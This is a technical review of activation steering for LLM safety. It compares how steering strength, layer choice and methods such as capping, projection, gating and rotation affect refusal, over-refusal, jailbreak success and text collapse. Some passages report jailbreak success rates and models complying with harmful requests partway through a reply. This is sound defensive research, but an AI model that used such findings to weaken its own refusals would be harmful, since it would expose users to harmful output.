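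The worst losses came from steering toward behaviours that are unusual in answers to academic questions. Steering the smaller model to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4. When the steering was for a concise style, accuracy was still 60.8%.

In these tests, accuracy and coherence fell together. Replies rated near 1 for coherence were accurate 30% to 35% of the time, while those rated 5 were accurate 70% to 90% of the time. But the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.3, so coherence explains roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because a reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, and incoherent replies often lacked one. The lower accuracy therefore reflects both faulty reasoning and unfinished answers.

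Prompting for refusal also has drawbacks. In the Phi-3 Mini tests, the safety prompt left mathematics and knowledge scores almost unchanged, but it made the model refuse 55.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, more than steering did at either strength. It also raised refusal of harmful WildGuard requests by only 11 points, compared with 32 for the weaker steering. An operator who cares most about preserving ability would prefer the prompt, while one who has to stop more harmful requests might accept the losses from steering.

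### When the stages come in another order

Some models skip the earlier stages. In Liu's single-neuron tests, Gemma 3 4B collapsed before the steering was strong enough to change refusal. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, ordinary steering towards refusal made Qwen2.5 7B refuse less often.

Refusal can also rise and then fall as steering strength increases. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, steering too strongly made Zamba2 7B comply with harmful requests again and made most of Falcon-Mamba 7B's replies collapse.

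Joad and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they steered Llama with directions built from autoencoder features. They write that more strength steadily increased both refusal and over-refusal, but in their detailed results, refusal of harmful requests fell for seven of the eleven directions between strengths of 1.0 and 1.2. The largest drop was from 97% to 77%, while the model still refused 95% of harmless requests. With the direction for help with crimes, the model refused 59% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones at the highest strength.

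Collapse doesn't easily explain this, since broken text should have lowered refusal on both kinds of request. The classifier might treat damaged text differently depending on the request, or the direction might suppress whatever the model uses to recognize harm. Reading the replies would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an operator can't assume the strongest setting gives the most protection.

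### Limits by model and sign

The strength at which text breaks down also has to be measured for each model. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, which tested steering on sycophancy, set a 20% limit on the share of replies with artifacts such as degenerate text. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below this limit at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5. At −6 it exceeded the limit in every condition but, unlike Mistral 7B, still wrote some usable text.

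Llama's limit on the negative side therefore lies between −2.5 and −6. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that collapse in this model can depend on the sign, so the positive limit may differ, and an operator who plans to use both signs has to test both.

Even the 20% limit would allow a setting at which 15% of replies are degenerate, so roughly one user in seven would get a broken answer. The limit is useful for deciding which experimental results are worth analysing, but a public service would need a much lower one.

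Changing the sign of the steering strength also changes which safety failures are likely. Steering against over-refusal can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests while its text stays fluent.

### Steering during fine-tuning

An audit of *preventative persona steering* found that safety behaviour shifted without a loss of capability, which suggests that the two don't always trade off. In this method, the operator adds a vector for an unwanted persona, such as a malicious one, during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. The vector is meant to supply the trait so that fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights.

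This result is a counterexample to the idea that safety and ability always trade off, but it doesn't show that strong steering is harmless during generation. During fine-tuning, the model's weights can adjust to the added vector, and the finished model generates text without it. In the other experiments, the vector was added to the activations during generation, and the weights had no chance to adjust. The audit also shows that safety can change while capability scores stay level, so a stable MMLU score isn't evidence that a model's safety behaviour has stayed the same.

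## How steering strength is set

The usable range of strengths differs between models, layers and behaviours, so an operator has to measure it for each combination. Testing many evenly spaced values takes a lot of work because each one requires generating and scoring a new set of replies. Researchers have proposed several more efficient search methods, and one method that calculates the strength from the activations.

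### The largest strength before degeneration

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a search in two steps:

1. Raise α from zero until the model clearly degenerates, and note the last value before that point, α⋆. The warning signs are next-token probabilities that pile up on a few tokens, or that hardly change from one prompt to another.
2. Between 0 and α⋆, choose the strength at which the target behaviour is most common while quality stays within a set budget. The budget could be a limit on how much cross-entropy may rise.

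An operator can check for both warning signs without generating full replies. If the most likely next token is the same after a question about bread and one about tax, the model has probably stopped using the prompt. Like other tests for identical outputs, this check works best on harmless prompts, and it can't detect a loop that starts later in the reply.

According to the theory, cross-entropy rises with the square of α at low strength, so one measurement there gives a first estimate of the largest α that keeps the loss within an allowed increase. If α = 1 raises the loss by 0.02 and the allowed increase is 0.1, the largest α is near √(0.1 / 0.02), or about 2.2. The operator still has to measure the loss at that strength, since the square law holds only for small α.

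In the simplified model, the combined probability of the target tokens never falls as α rises. The best strength in the second step is therefore always the largest one the budget allows, so the result depends entirely on the size of the budget, which the paper does not specify. Cross-entropy on ordinary text is also a poor measure of over-refusal, so an operator who steers towards refusal needs a separate limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse.

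### Searching for a target coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, decide on the text quality first and then look for the strength that produces it. A judge model rates the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers set a target for the average, such as 80. They find the strength by binary search:

1. Start with a range for α from 0 to 10.
2. Steer at the midpoint of the range and measure the average coherence of the replies.
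3. If coherence is above the target, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or a set number of steps has passed.
5. Take the two tested strengths with coherence just above and just below the target, and interpolate between their scores for the behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour scores 60 at a coherence of 82, and 72 at a coherence of 76. A coherence of 80 is a third of the way from 82 to 76, so the estimated score there is 64.

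Halving the range ten times narrows it from 10 to just under 0.01, whereas an even sweep at that spacing would need about 1,000 strengths. Heyman and Vandeputte sample ten replies to each of 20 questions at each strength tested, so a full search takes roughly 2,000 replies per trait.

The search is mainly used to compare steering methods at equal text quality. The table shows three ways of computing a vector for a single layer of Qwen2.5 7B, with scores averaged over the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The last column gives scores at the coherence the model reached when a prompt told it to show the trait.

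| How the vector is computed | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to match the activations that prompting produces | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Training to make the prompted replies more likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

Difference of means leads slightly at a coherence of 80 but is far behind at the coherence that prompting achieves. A comparison at one coherence level therefore may not hold at another, so an operator should set the target coherence to what the application needs.

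Replies can average 80 for coherence even if some of them have collapsed. Under the judge's instructions, only answers without hallucinations can score 100, so steering towards hallucination may lower the coherence score even when the text reads well.

Binary search assumes that coherence falls steadily as α rises. Bosco and Srinivasan found that it did not when they steered the input to the part of Falcon-Mamba 7B that combines information across tokens. Relative strength here is the size of the push relative to the length of that input, not the length of the residual stream.

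| Relative strength | Coherent replies | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 87.5% | 46.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 57.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A search between 0 and 4 for 80% coherence would start at 2, find 87.1% and move up. It would never test lower strengths, so it would miss the collapse at 1 and settle somewhere above 2. The recovery at 2 may not be real, because a jumble of varied words can pass the coherence check. Testing a few widely spaced strengths first and reading some of the replies would reveal the problem.

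### Calibrating each model separately

Bosco and Srinivasan calibrate the strength, which they call the gain, for every model they steer:

1. Choose the layers and compute the refusal direction for that model.
2. Steer a small set of held-out prompts at several strengths.
3. Discard the strengths at which the text becomes repetitive.
4. Keep the largest strength that remains.

When they compare places to steer, they change the last step and report the strength with the lowest attack success rate among those at which at least 90% of replies are coherent. Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B show that the two rules can lead to quite different choices. In these tests, they steered the residual stream with a direction computed from the output of attention and used 40 prompts at each strength.

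| Relative strength | Llama, attack success | Llama, coherent | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.05 | 20% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 42.5% | 100% | 72.5% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 85% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

If at least 90% of replies must be coherent, the largest allowed strength for Llama is 0.1, where attacks succeed more often than without steering. The lowest attack success rate within this limit is 20%, at a strength of 0.05. An operator who ignored coherence would choose 0.2 for Llama, where 60% of the replies were broken. For Mistral, the attack success rate is 87.5% at the largest strength tested, compared with 60% at 0.15 or 0.2.

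Choosing the lowest attack success rate among coherent settings is therefore the better rule, though 40 prompts are too few to distinguish settings with similar rates. Llama's improvement from 27.5% to 20% comes from only three replies. The rule also doesn't account for how the model handles harmless requests. In the Falcon-Mamba table, following it would mean choosing a relative strength of 0.5, at which the model refused every harmless request.

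A gain that suits one model can be far too strong or too weak for another. Bosco and Srinivasan used a gain of 3 in Mistral, 4 in Falcon-Mamba and 16 in RWKV-6, a recurrent model. The gains differ partly because activations differ in scale. At the components they steered, activations had a typical length of 0.79 in Mistral and 27 in RWKV-6, so a gain of 16 is about 20 times the typical length in Mistral and 0.6 times that in RWKV-6.

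Matching the relative strength removes the difference in scale, but models also differ in how sensitive they are to steering. With a direction computed from the residual stream, Llama gave no coherent replies at a relative strength of 0.15. RWKV-6 stayed coherent at a relative strength of 4, and its attack success rate was 47.5%, the same as without steering. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that models with stronger safety training need a smaller gain, perhaps because they start closer to refusing.

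Setting the gain too high made Llama's text incoherent, but it made Zamba2 7B comply with harmful requests again in fluent text. Calibration therefore has to measure harmful compliance as well as coherence.

### Calculating strength from distances

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculate a separate strength for each input. They work with models that accept images or video as well as text, and they compute the refusal direction from text alone. After selecting a layer with a separate score, they proceed as follows:

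1. Average the activations for text prompts that the model accepts, and do the same for prompts that it refuses. These averages are the two *centroids*. Let d be the direction of length one that points from the accepting centroid to the refusing one.
2. Take the activation for a new input and subtract the average activation for randomly coloured images, which removes what images have in common. Call the result h.
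3. Measure how far h extends along d. If the value is zero or negative, treat the input as safe and leave it alone. Otherwise, let s be the part of h that lies along d.
4. Let r be the distance from h to the nearer centroid, and calculate the strength:

α = r / ‖s‖

5. Add αs to the original activation.

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to ‖s‖ to avoid dividing by zero. D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around the activation a *trust region*. They reason that a step within this region stays in the part of activation space their examples cover, while a longer step might not.

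As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the accepting centroid is at (−3, 0), the refusing centroid is at (5, 0), and a new input has h = (2, 4). The input is √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 from the accepting centroid and √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the refusing one, so r = 5. The part of h along d is s = (2, 0), which has length 2, so the strength is α = 5 / 2 = 2.5 and the edit moves the input to (7, 4). The method would not move an input at (−2, 4).

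Because α is r divided by the length of s, the added vector always has length r. An input barely classified as unsafe therefore gets the full push, while a nearly identical input just across the boundary gets none. The push also grows when an input is far from both centroids. For example, an input at (2, 12) would move by about 12.4, even though the text examples provide the least information about activations that far away. The formula gives the push a reasonable scale but doesn't guarantee that the later layers can use the resulting activation.

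To test the method, the researchers asked five models to describe safe and unsafe images. They also measured accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions that include images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before and after | Safe images refused, before and after | MMMU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
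| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The method made every model refuse more unsafe images, and four of the five kept their accuracy on MMMU. In earlier tests with fixed strengths up to 3, higher values made the models refuse more safe images along with the unsafe ones, and Gemma's safety already declined at 2. But those tests also lacked the subtraction in step 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of calculating the strength. The researchers also tested removing the layer selection, the subtraction and the rule for sparing safe inputs one at a time, but never the strength formula. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images, so much of the method's success depends on that step.

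D'Incà and colleagues identify refusals by matching fixed phrases, so some of the refusals they count may be broken text. They attribute Qwen3.5's loss of accuracy to over-refusal. If so, the model began refusing exam questions while still describing almost all the safe images, and an operator who tested only image descriptions would have missed the problem.

### Choosing strength and layers together

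The best strength depends on the layer window, so an operator has to test the two together. The grid below shows invented results for a model that, without steering, complies with 40% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless ones. Each cell gives harmful compliance as a percentage of harmful prompts, over-refusal as a percentage of harmless prompts, and collapse as a percentage of all replies. The strengths are relative strengths at each layer.

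| Layers steered | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 only | 38 / 3 / 0 | 33 / 4 / 0 | 22 / 6 / 0 | 12 / 14 / 1 |
| Layers 13 to 18 | 30 / 4 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 1 | 6 / 24 / 4 | 2 / 31 / 45 |
| All 32 layers | 15 / 9 / 2 | 7 / 20 / 18 | 1 / 12 / 74 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Steering all 32 layers at a strength of 0.4 collapses every reply, so the model neither complies nor refuses. Harmful compliance and over-refusal are therefore both zero, and an operator who compared settings on harmful compliance alone, or on both measures, would choose this one.

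A safer approach is to set limits on collapse and over-refusal first, then choose the cell with the lowest harmful compliance among those that meet them. With limits of 2% for collapse and 10% for over-refusal, six cells qualify, and steering layers 13 to 18 at a strength of 0.1 gives the lowest harmful compliance, 14%. If the operator accepted 15% over-refusal, steering layer 16 at 0.4 would lower harmful compliance to 12%. The operator has to choose the limits based on how much each kind of failure matters in the application, because a search procedure can't determine them.

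Steering all 32 layers at a strength of 0.05 gives almost the same result as the chosen setting, with 15% harmful compliance. But if the strength relative to the residual stream is twice what was intended, collapse rises to 4% with six layers and to 18% with all 32. Relative strength varies between prompts, so the six-layer window is less likely to fail in use.

### Checking the final choice

The best score in a grid search is partly luck. Suppose all twelve settings have a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, and the operator tests each on its own sample of 40 harmful prompts. There is about a 63% chance that at least one setting shows a measured rate of 2.5% or less. Retesting the chosen setting on prompts not used in the search gives a fairer estimate. Even then, a setting that produces no harmful answers on 40 prompts could have a true rate of around 7%.

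The held-out prompts should also include several kinds of attack. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on Mistral, steering cut the success rate of one jailbreak, which dictates the opening words of the reply, from 98% to 14%. But it raised the success rate of a role-play jailbreak from 63.5% to 78%. An operator who set the strength using only the first jailbreak would have made the model more vulnerable to the second.

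Harmless prompts should be similarly varied, including ordinary requests, questions that only sound dangerous, and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Refusal rates on the first two types show whether the model has become too cautious, and accuracy on the third can reveal damage even when the text is still fluent.

Test replies also have to be as long as those in actual use, because the risk of collapse grows with length. Bosco and Srinivasan's main comparison across models used replies of only 64 tokens.

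A steered model can also begin to comply partway through a reply. Under the role-play jailbreak, 169 of 200 steered replies from Falcon-Mamba opened with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, up from 13 without steering. At least 28 of these then went on to answer, with wording such as "however, here is a step-by-step guide". The judge, which scored whole replies, rated 30% as harmful. Raising the gain suppressed the late answers but made the text degenerate, so no single strength along this direction prevented late compliance while keeping the text intact.

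## Steering methods designed to avoid collapse

Fixed-strength addition applies the same edit to every token, so raising α enough to steer the hardest cases steers the easy ones too far. Some methods try to avoid this by making the edit depend on the current activation, and others by steering fewer tokens, layers or components.

### Moving activations to a target

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared three edits at a single layer. All three use a direction of length one that separates good replies from bad ones, and a boundary m that a simple classifier places between the two groups. Let ρ be a token's *projection*, which is how far its activation extends along the direction. The edits change ρ as follows:

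- **Fixed addition:** ρ ← ρ + αΔ, where Δ is the distance between the averages of the two groups.
- **Target projection:** if ρ is below m, ρ ← μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the good group.
- **Mirror projection:** if ρ is below m, ρ ← ρ + 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, the bad and good averages are at −2 and 2, and σ is 0.5. The table shows where three tokens end up if α is 1 for fixed addition, 2 for target projection and 1 for mirror projection.

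| Projection before steering | Fixed addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last token needed no correction. Fixed addition still moves it to six standard deviations above the good average, while the other two edits leave it unchanged.

To test the edits, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide a mistake from a user or be dismissive towards someone in distress. They then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Llama, which scored 82% on MMLU without steering.

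| System prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Bad prompt, fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | 66% | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 79% | 71 | 95 | 82% |

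Mirror projection did the least damage, but it also restored the least honesty. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fixed addition harms general ability the most. Under honesty steering, however, target projection lowered MMLU scores slightly more, by 16 points compared with 13 for fixed addition. The honesty boundary separates honest from dishonest replies, but ordinary text can fall on either side of it. In Llama, the activations for ordinary questions lie near or below the boundary, so target projection moved them all the way to the target as if they were dishonest. Mirror projection moved them less because it scales the push to the distance from the boundary.

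The best target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the honest average, but that standard deviation describes averages over whole replies, which vary much less than single tokens. If the tokens in a 300-token reply varied independently, each would vary about 17 times as much as the reply's average, and the target would be only about two single-token standard deviations away. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true distance is probably larger. Fixed addition produced a distance about three times as large as the target's.

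The difference in text quality grew over longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering in Llama, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with fixed addition. It rose less with target projection and stayed stable with mirror projection. At fixed strengths of 4 and above, the average single reply grew from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of these replies probably reached it.

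In Qwen, fixed addition raised honesty the most, to 80, compared with 66 for target projection and 54 for mirror projection. All three kept coherence at 92 or 93. At higher strengths, fixed addition's coherence collapsed, while the two projection methods stayed coherent over the whole range tested. Their main advantage in Qwen is therefore a wider margin for error in choosing α.

### Capping

*Activation capping* also acts only on activations below a threshold, but it raises them no further than the threshold itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply it along a direction that runs from the model's role-playing of other characters, such as ghosts and pirates, to its usual assistant persona. In their tests, models that had drifted away from this persona were more likely to give harmful replies. The edit is:

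h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one and τ is the threshold. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a minimum for the projection. If τ is 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5, and a projection of 8 stays the same.

Capping is better suited than addition to a wide range of layers, because later layers add only what is needed to keep the residual stream at the floor. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They got the best results by capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

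With these settings, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a persona. Performance held steady, and a few scores rose slightly, on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model kept the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused.

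These results probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They also compare capping with an unsteered model, so the figures don't show how much better it is than fixed addition. Around 40% of the harmful replies remained after capping.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 sample replies, and they report that this is close to the assistant's average. That is surprising because most of the samples were role-play, which should lie below the assistant's average and so place that average high in the distribution. An operator who copies the method should check whether the threshold falls near the assistant's average, whatever its percentile.

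A threshold may also fail outside the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If the model's normal activations in another language lie below the English floor, capping will change every ordinary reply. If they lie well above it, the model can drift far before capping takes effect.

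### Staying within the known distribution

A floor on one projection doesn't limit how large the push can be. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, add such a limit. Their method works in four steps:

1. At each layer, record the activation at the end of every prompt. Separate the prompts on which the model naturally shows the target behaviour from the rest, and compute the difference-of-means vector v.
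2. Reduce the activations to the few directions along which they vary most, which together account for about 40% of the variance.
3. Measure how far each activation in the target group lies from the group's average, in units of the group's spread in that direction. This is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Set a limit, ε, that 95% of the group falls within.
4. During generation, give each token the largest α that keeps its activation within ε of the group's average.

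They steer only the layers where v alone classifies the examples with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.7.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the target group has its average at (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 2 vertically. The limit is ε = 2, and the steering vector is (1, 0).

| Activation before | α | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
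| (0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 5.3 | (5.3, 3) |
| (0, 5) | 4 | (4, 5) |
| (8, 0) | −2 | (6, 0) |

The activation at (0, 5) can't reach the permitted region by moving horizontally, so the method moves it as close as possible. The one at (8, 0) is already too far along, and the published formula gives a negative α that moves it back. Every other activation ends at the far edge of the region rather than its centre, so the edit is strong as well as limited.

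Vogels and colleagues compared the method with fixed addition on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested MERA, which adjusts steering strength to the input but doesn't cap it. The table gives averages over the six models for open-ended replies. The success figures are the share of initially wrong replies that steering corrected. A negative figure means steering made correct replies wrong.

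| Method | Hallucination | Preference for immediate rewards | Refusal | Perplexity, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 25% | 52% | 86% | 4.7 |
| MERA | 27% | 49% | −22% | 7.7 |
| Fixed addition, α = 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 66% | 4.6 |
| Fixed addition, α = 1 | 6% | 5% | 84% | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering changed behaviour the most overall and kept perplexity close to that of fixed addition. Part of its lead may come from stronger steering. In Gemma 2 2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was 2.6 times that of fixed addition at α = 1 in the hallucination tests, and 4.1 times in the reward tests. In the refusal tests it was only 1.5 times as strong, and fixed addition did equally well with lower perplexity. The researchers tried only two fixed strengths, so a larger α might have closed the gap on the other behaviours. Adaptive strength should still have an advantage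 across prompts that need very different amounts of steering.

MERA's failure on refusal shows that adapting the steering strength isn't enough to prevent collapse. In one printed reply, its output became repetitions of "Here", while In-Distribution Steering produced readable text. As Vogels and colleagues implemented it, MERA raises low projections to a threshold, which is mathematically the same edit as activation capping. They calibrated that threshold on a dataset for detecting spam messages and used it for every behaviour. The collapse may therefore be due more to a badly set threshold than to the edit itself, and capping carries the same risk.

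In-Distribution Steering limits activations only in the directions kept in the second step, so an activation can satisfy the limit and still be far outside the normal range in the other directions, which hold 60% of the variance. Keeping more directions doesn't solve this, because steering worked best when the kept directions held 30% to 42% of the variance. This is probably because distances become unreliable in high dimensions. The method also takes its limits from the last token of a prompt but applies them to every token of the reply, where normal activations may differ.

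### Deciding when to steer

The methods above mostly limit how far an activation moves. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), adds a gate that controls whether it moves at all. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates the probability p that the current token belongs to unwanted text. When the underlying method is addition, the edit becomes:

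h ← h + pαv

With α = 2, a token with p = 0.05 gets a push of 0.1v, and one with p = 0.9 gets 1.8v. The researchers train each classifier on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. The neutral examples address the problem Herbster and colleagues had with honesty in Llama, because the classifier learns from them where ordinary text lies.

The gate can also limit how much steering builds up across layers. Each classifier receives activations that earlier layers have already steered. If those layers have moved a token away from the unwanted group, p falls and later layers steer it less.

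Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate on toxic prompts. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Fixed addition | Addition with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
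| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gated version also produced less toxic text than *AlphaSteer*, MERA and a third conditional method in all three models. However, the tests on Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions use neutral text, where the gate should be almost closed, so they show that the gate protects ordinary text at higher strengths. They provide little evidence that replies to toxic prompts remain readable, and a toxicity classifier could score nonsense as non-toxic.

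The paper's examples suggest that this is a real problem. They use bananas as a harmless substitute for toxicity and steer a model away from them. One prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, and the other began a story about an old man in a forest. With ungated addition at α = 1, the model still mentioned bananas in response to the monkey prompt and turned the story into a passage about computer code. With the gate and α = 2, it continued the story normally but wrote that the monkey lived in a text file. The gate prevented the damage on the neutral prompt, but it opened on the monkey prompt, where the stronger steering made the text incoherent.

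The gate also depends on the accuracy of its classifiers. If a classifier can't separate the two groups, p stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the full push, much like ordinary steering. An operator can skip such layers, and in the banana test the researchers steered only layers where the classifier was more than 75% accurate.

### Rotation at selected layers

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates the residual stream by an angle θ within a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and a second direction perpendicular to it. The rotation preserves the length of the part of the stream in this plane and leaves the rest alone, so the length of the whole stream doesn't change.

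*Selective Steering* argues that *Angular Steering*, an earlier rotation method, breaks small models because its formula distorts the length of the activations. But the formula, as printed in *Selective Steering*, also preserves length. It replaces the part of the activation in the rotation plane with another part of the same length, at right angles to the rest, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total length can't change. The methods differ in that *Angular Steering* turns every activation *to* the same angle, while *Selective Steering* turns each one *by* the same angle.

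Suppose the part of the stream in the plane is (3, 4) and the rest has length 12, so the whole stream has length 13. For θ = 90°, *Angular Steering* produces (0, 5) and *Selective Steering* produces (−4, 3). Both keep the stream's length at 13. But *Angular Steering* would also turn (4, 3) or (5, 0) into (0, 5), so it erases any information about the prompt that was encoded in the original angle.

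An edit can therefore preserve length and still cause collapse. In the extreme case, it could replace the stream with a vector of equal length along the steering direction, which would erase the prompt. Length also matters less than it might seem because, after normalization, adding a vector has the same effect on the next component as a rotation. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, the relative strengths of 1.37 to 1.65 at which Liu's Qwen and Llama models collapsed would rotate the stream by 54 to 59 degrees. A length-preserving rotation by the same angle towards the same vector would give the next component the same input.

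A rotation in one plane does less damage when less of the stream lies in that plane. If the part in the plane is 10% as long as the stream, even a half turn within the plane changes the stream's direction by only about 11 degrees, compared with 128 degrees if that part is 90% as long.

This may explain why the choice of layers matters. Dang and Ngo project the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts onto the behaviour's direction, and steer only layers where the two projections have opposite signs. They would steer a layer with averages at 2 and −1, but not one with averages at 5 and 2, although the gap is the same. When both averages have the same sign, harmless prompts also have a component along the direction, so rotating it disturbs them too. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two groups overlapped near zero in the early layers, separated with opposite signs in the middle layers and moved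 closer together again in the late layers.

*Selective Steering* kept perplexity below the researchers' limit in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, at every angle they tested, in steps of 10 degrees. *Angular Steering* often exceeded that limit, especially in small models. On 100 school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 2B solved 70 without steering, 69 with *Selective Steering* and none with fixed addition. Qwen2.5 3B solved 88 both without steering and with *Selective Steering*, and none with fixed addition.

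The comparison with fixed addition is less reliable than it appears from these numbers. It tested addition at only one setting, and a weaker one might have kept the text intact. Addition and the standard version of *Angular Steering* also have identical scores on all four measures for all eight models in the refusal tests. Two different operations are very unlikely to produce that result, so some of the figures may come from the same runs.

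The refusal tests measured how far each method could weaken refusal, so they don't show whether *Selective Steering* can make a model refuse more harmful requests without over-refusal. They also add to the evidence that judges disagree about broken text. In the two Gemma models, where fixed addition scored at most 1% on every benchmark, one judge labelled all its replies harmful and another labelled none harmful.

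### Steering a few attention heads

Every method described so far edits a whole layer's output or the residual stream, which mixes information about facts, grammar, style and more. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest that collapse happens partly because steering the stream amplifies unrelated content in the vector. They instead steer individual *attention heads*, the parallel units within an attention component, each of which adds its own output to the stream.

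They looked for the heads that shape a model's persona in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. First, they computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer and found where its direction changed abruptly, which was at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Then they scored each head at that layer by the dot product between its own contribution to the vector and the vector for the whole attention component:

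score of head i = vᵢ · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H)

Here H is the number of heads. The scores add up to the squared length of the total vector, so each score measures how much of that total a head accounts for. If the total is 100 and three heads score 30, 25 and 20, they account for 75% of it. In each model, the same three heads scored far above the others for every persona tested. The researchers call them *Style Modulation Heads*.

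Izawa and colleagues report that steering only these heads produced the desired personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The edit changes only the output of three heads at one layer, so it leaves the rest of the stream at that layer untouched. CircuitSteer is also meant to remove unrelated content, but it does this by selecting features across several layers.

The study also measured how ordinary residual-stream steering breaks down for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when a persona's vector was added than when it was subtracted. The researchers attribute this to extreme personas being further from the model's normal output than neutral ones. If so, an operator has more room to suppress an unwanted trait than to induce one, though too much suppression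 also made the text incoherent.

Standard tests missed much of this collapse. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only at strengths higher than those at which coherence collapsed.

Herbster and colleagues found almost the opposite for MMLU, which was the most sensitive of their three ability tests. The difference may arise because they steered every token, including the question, while Izawa and colleagues steered only the reply. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which the model may choose before steering on the reply has had much effect. In a long reply, the same steering acts on hundreds of tokens and can do more damage. A stable MMLU score is therefore especially weak evidence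 of readable text when the steering covers only the reply.

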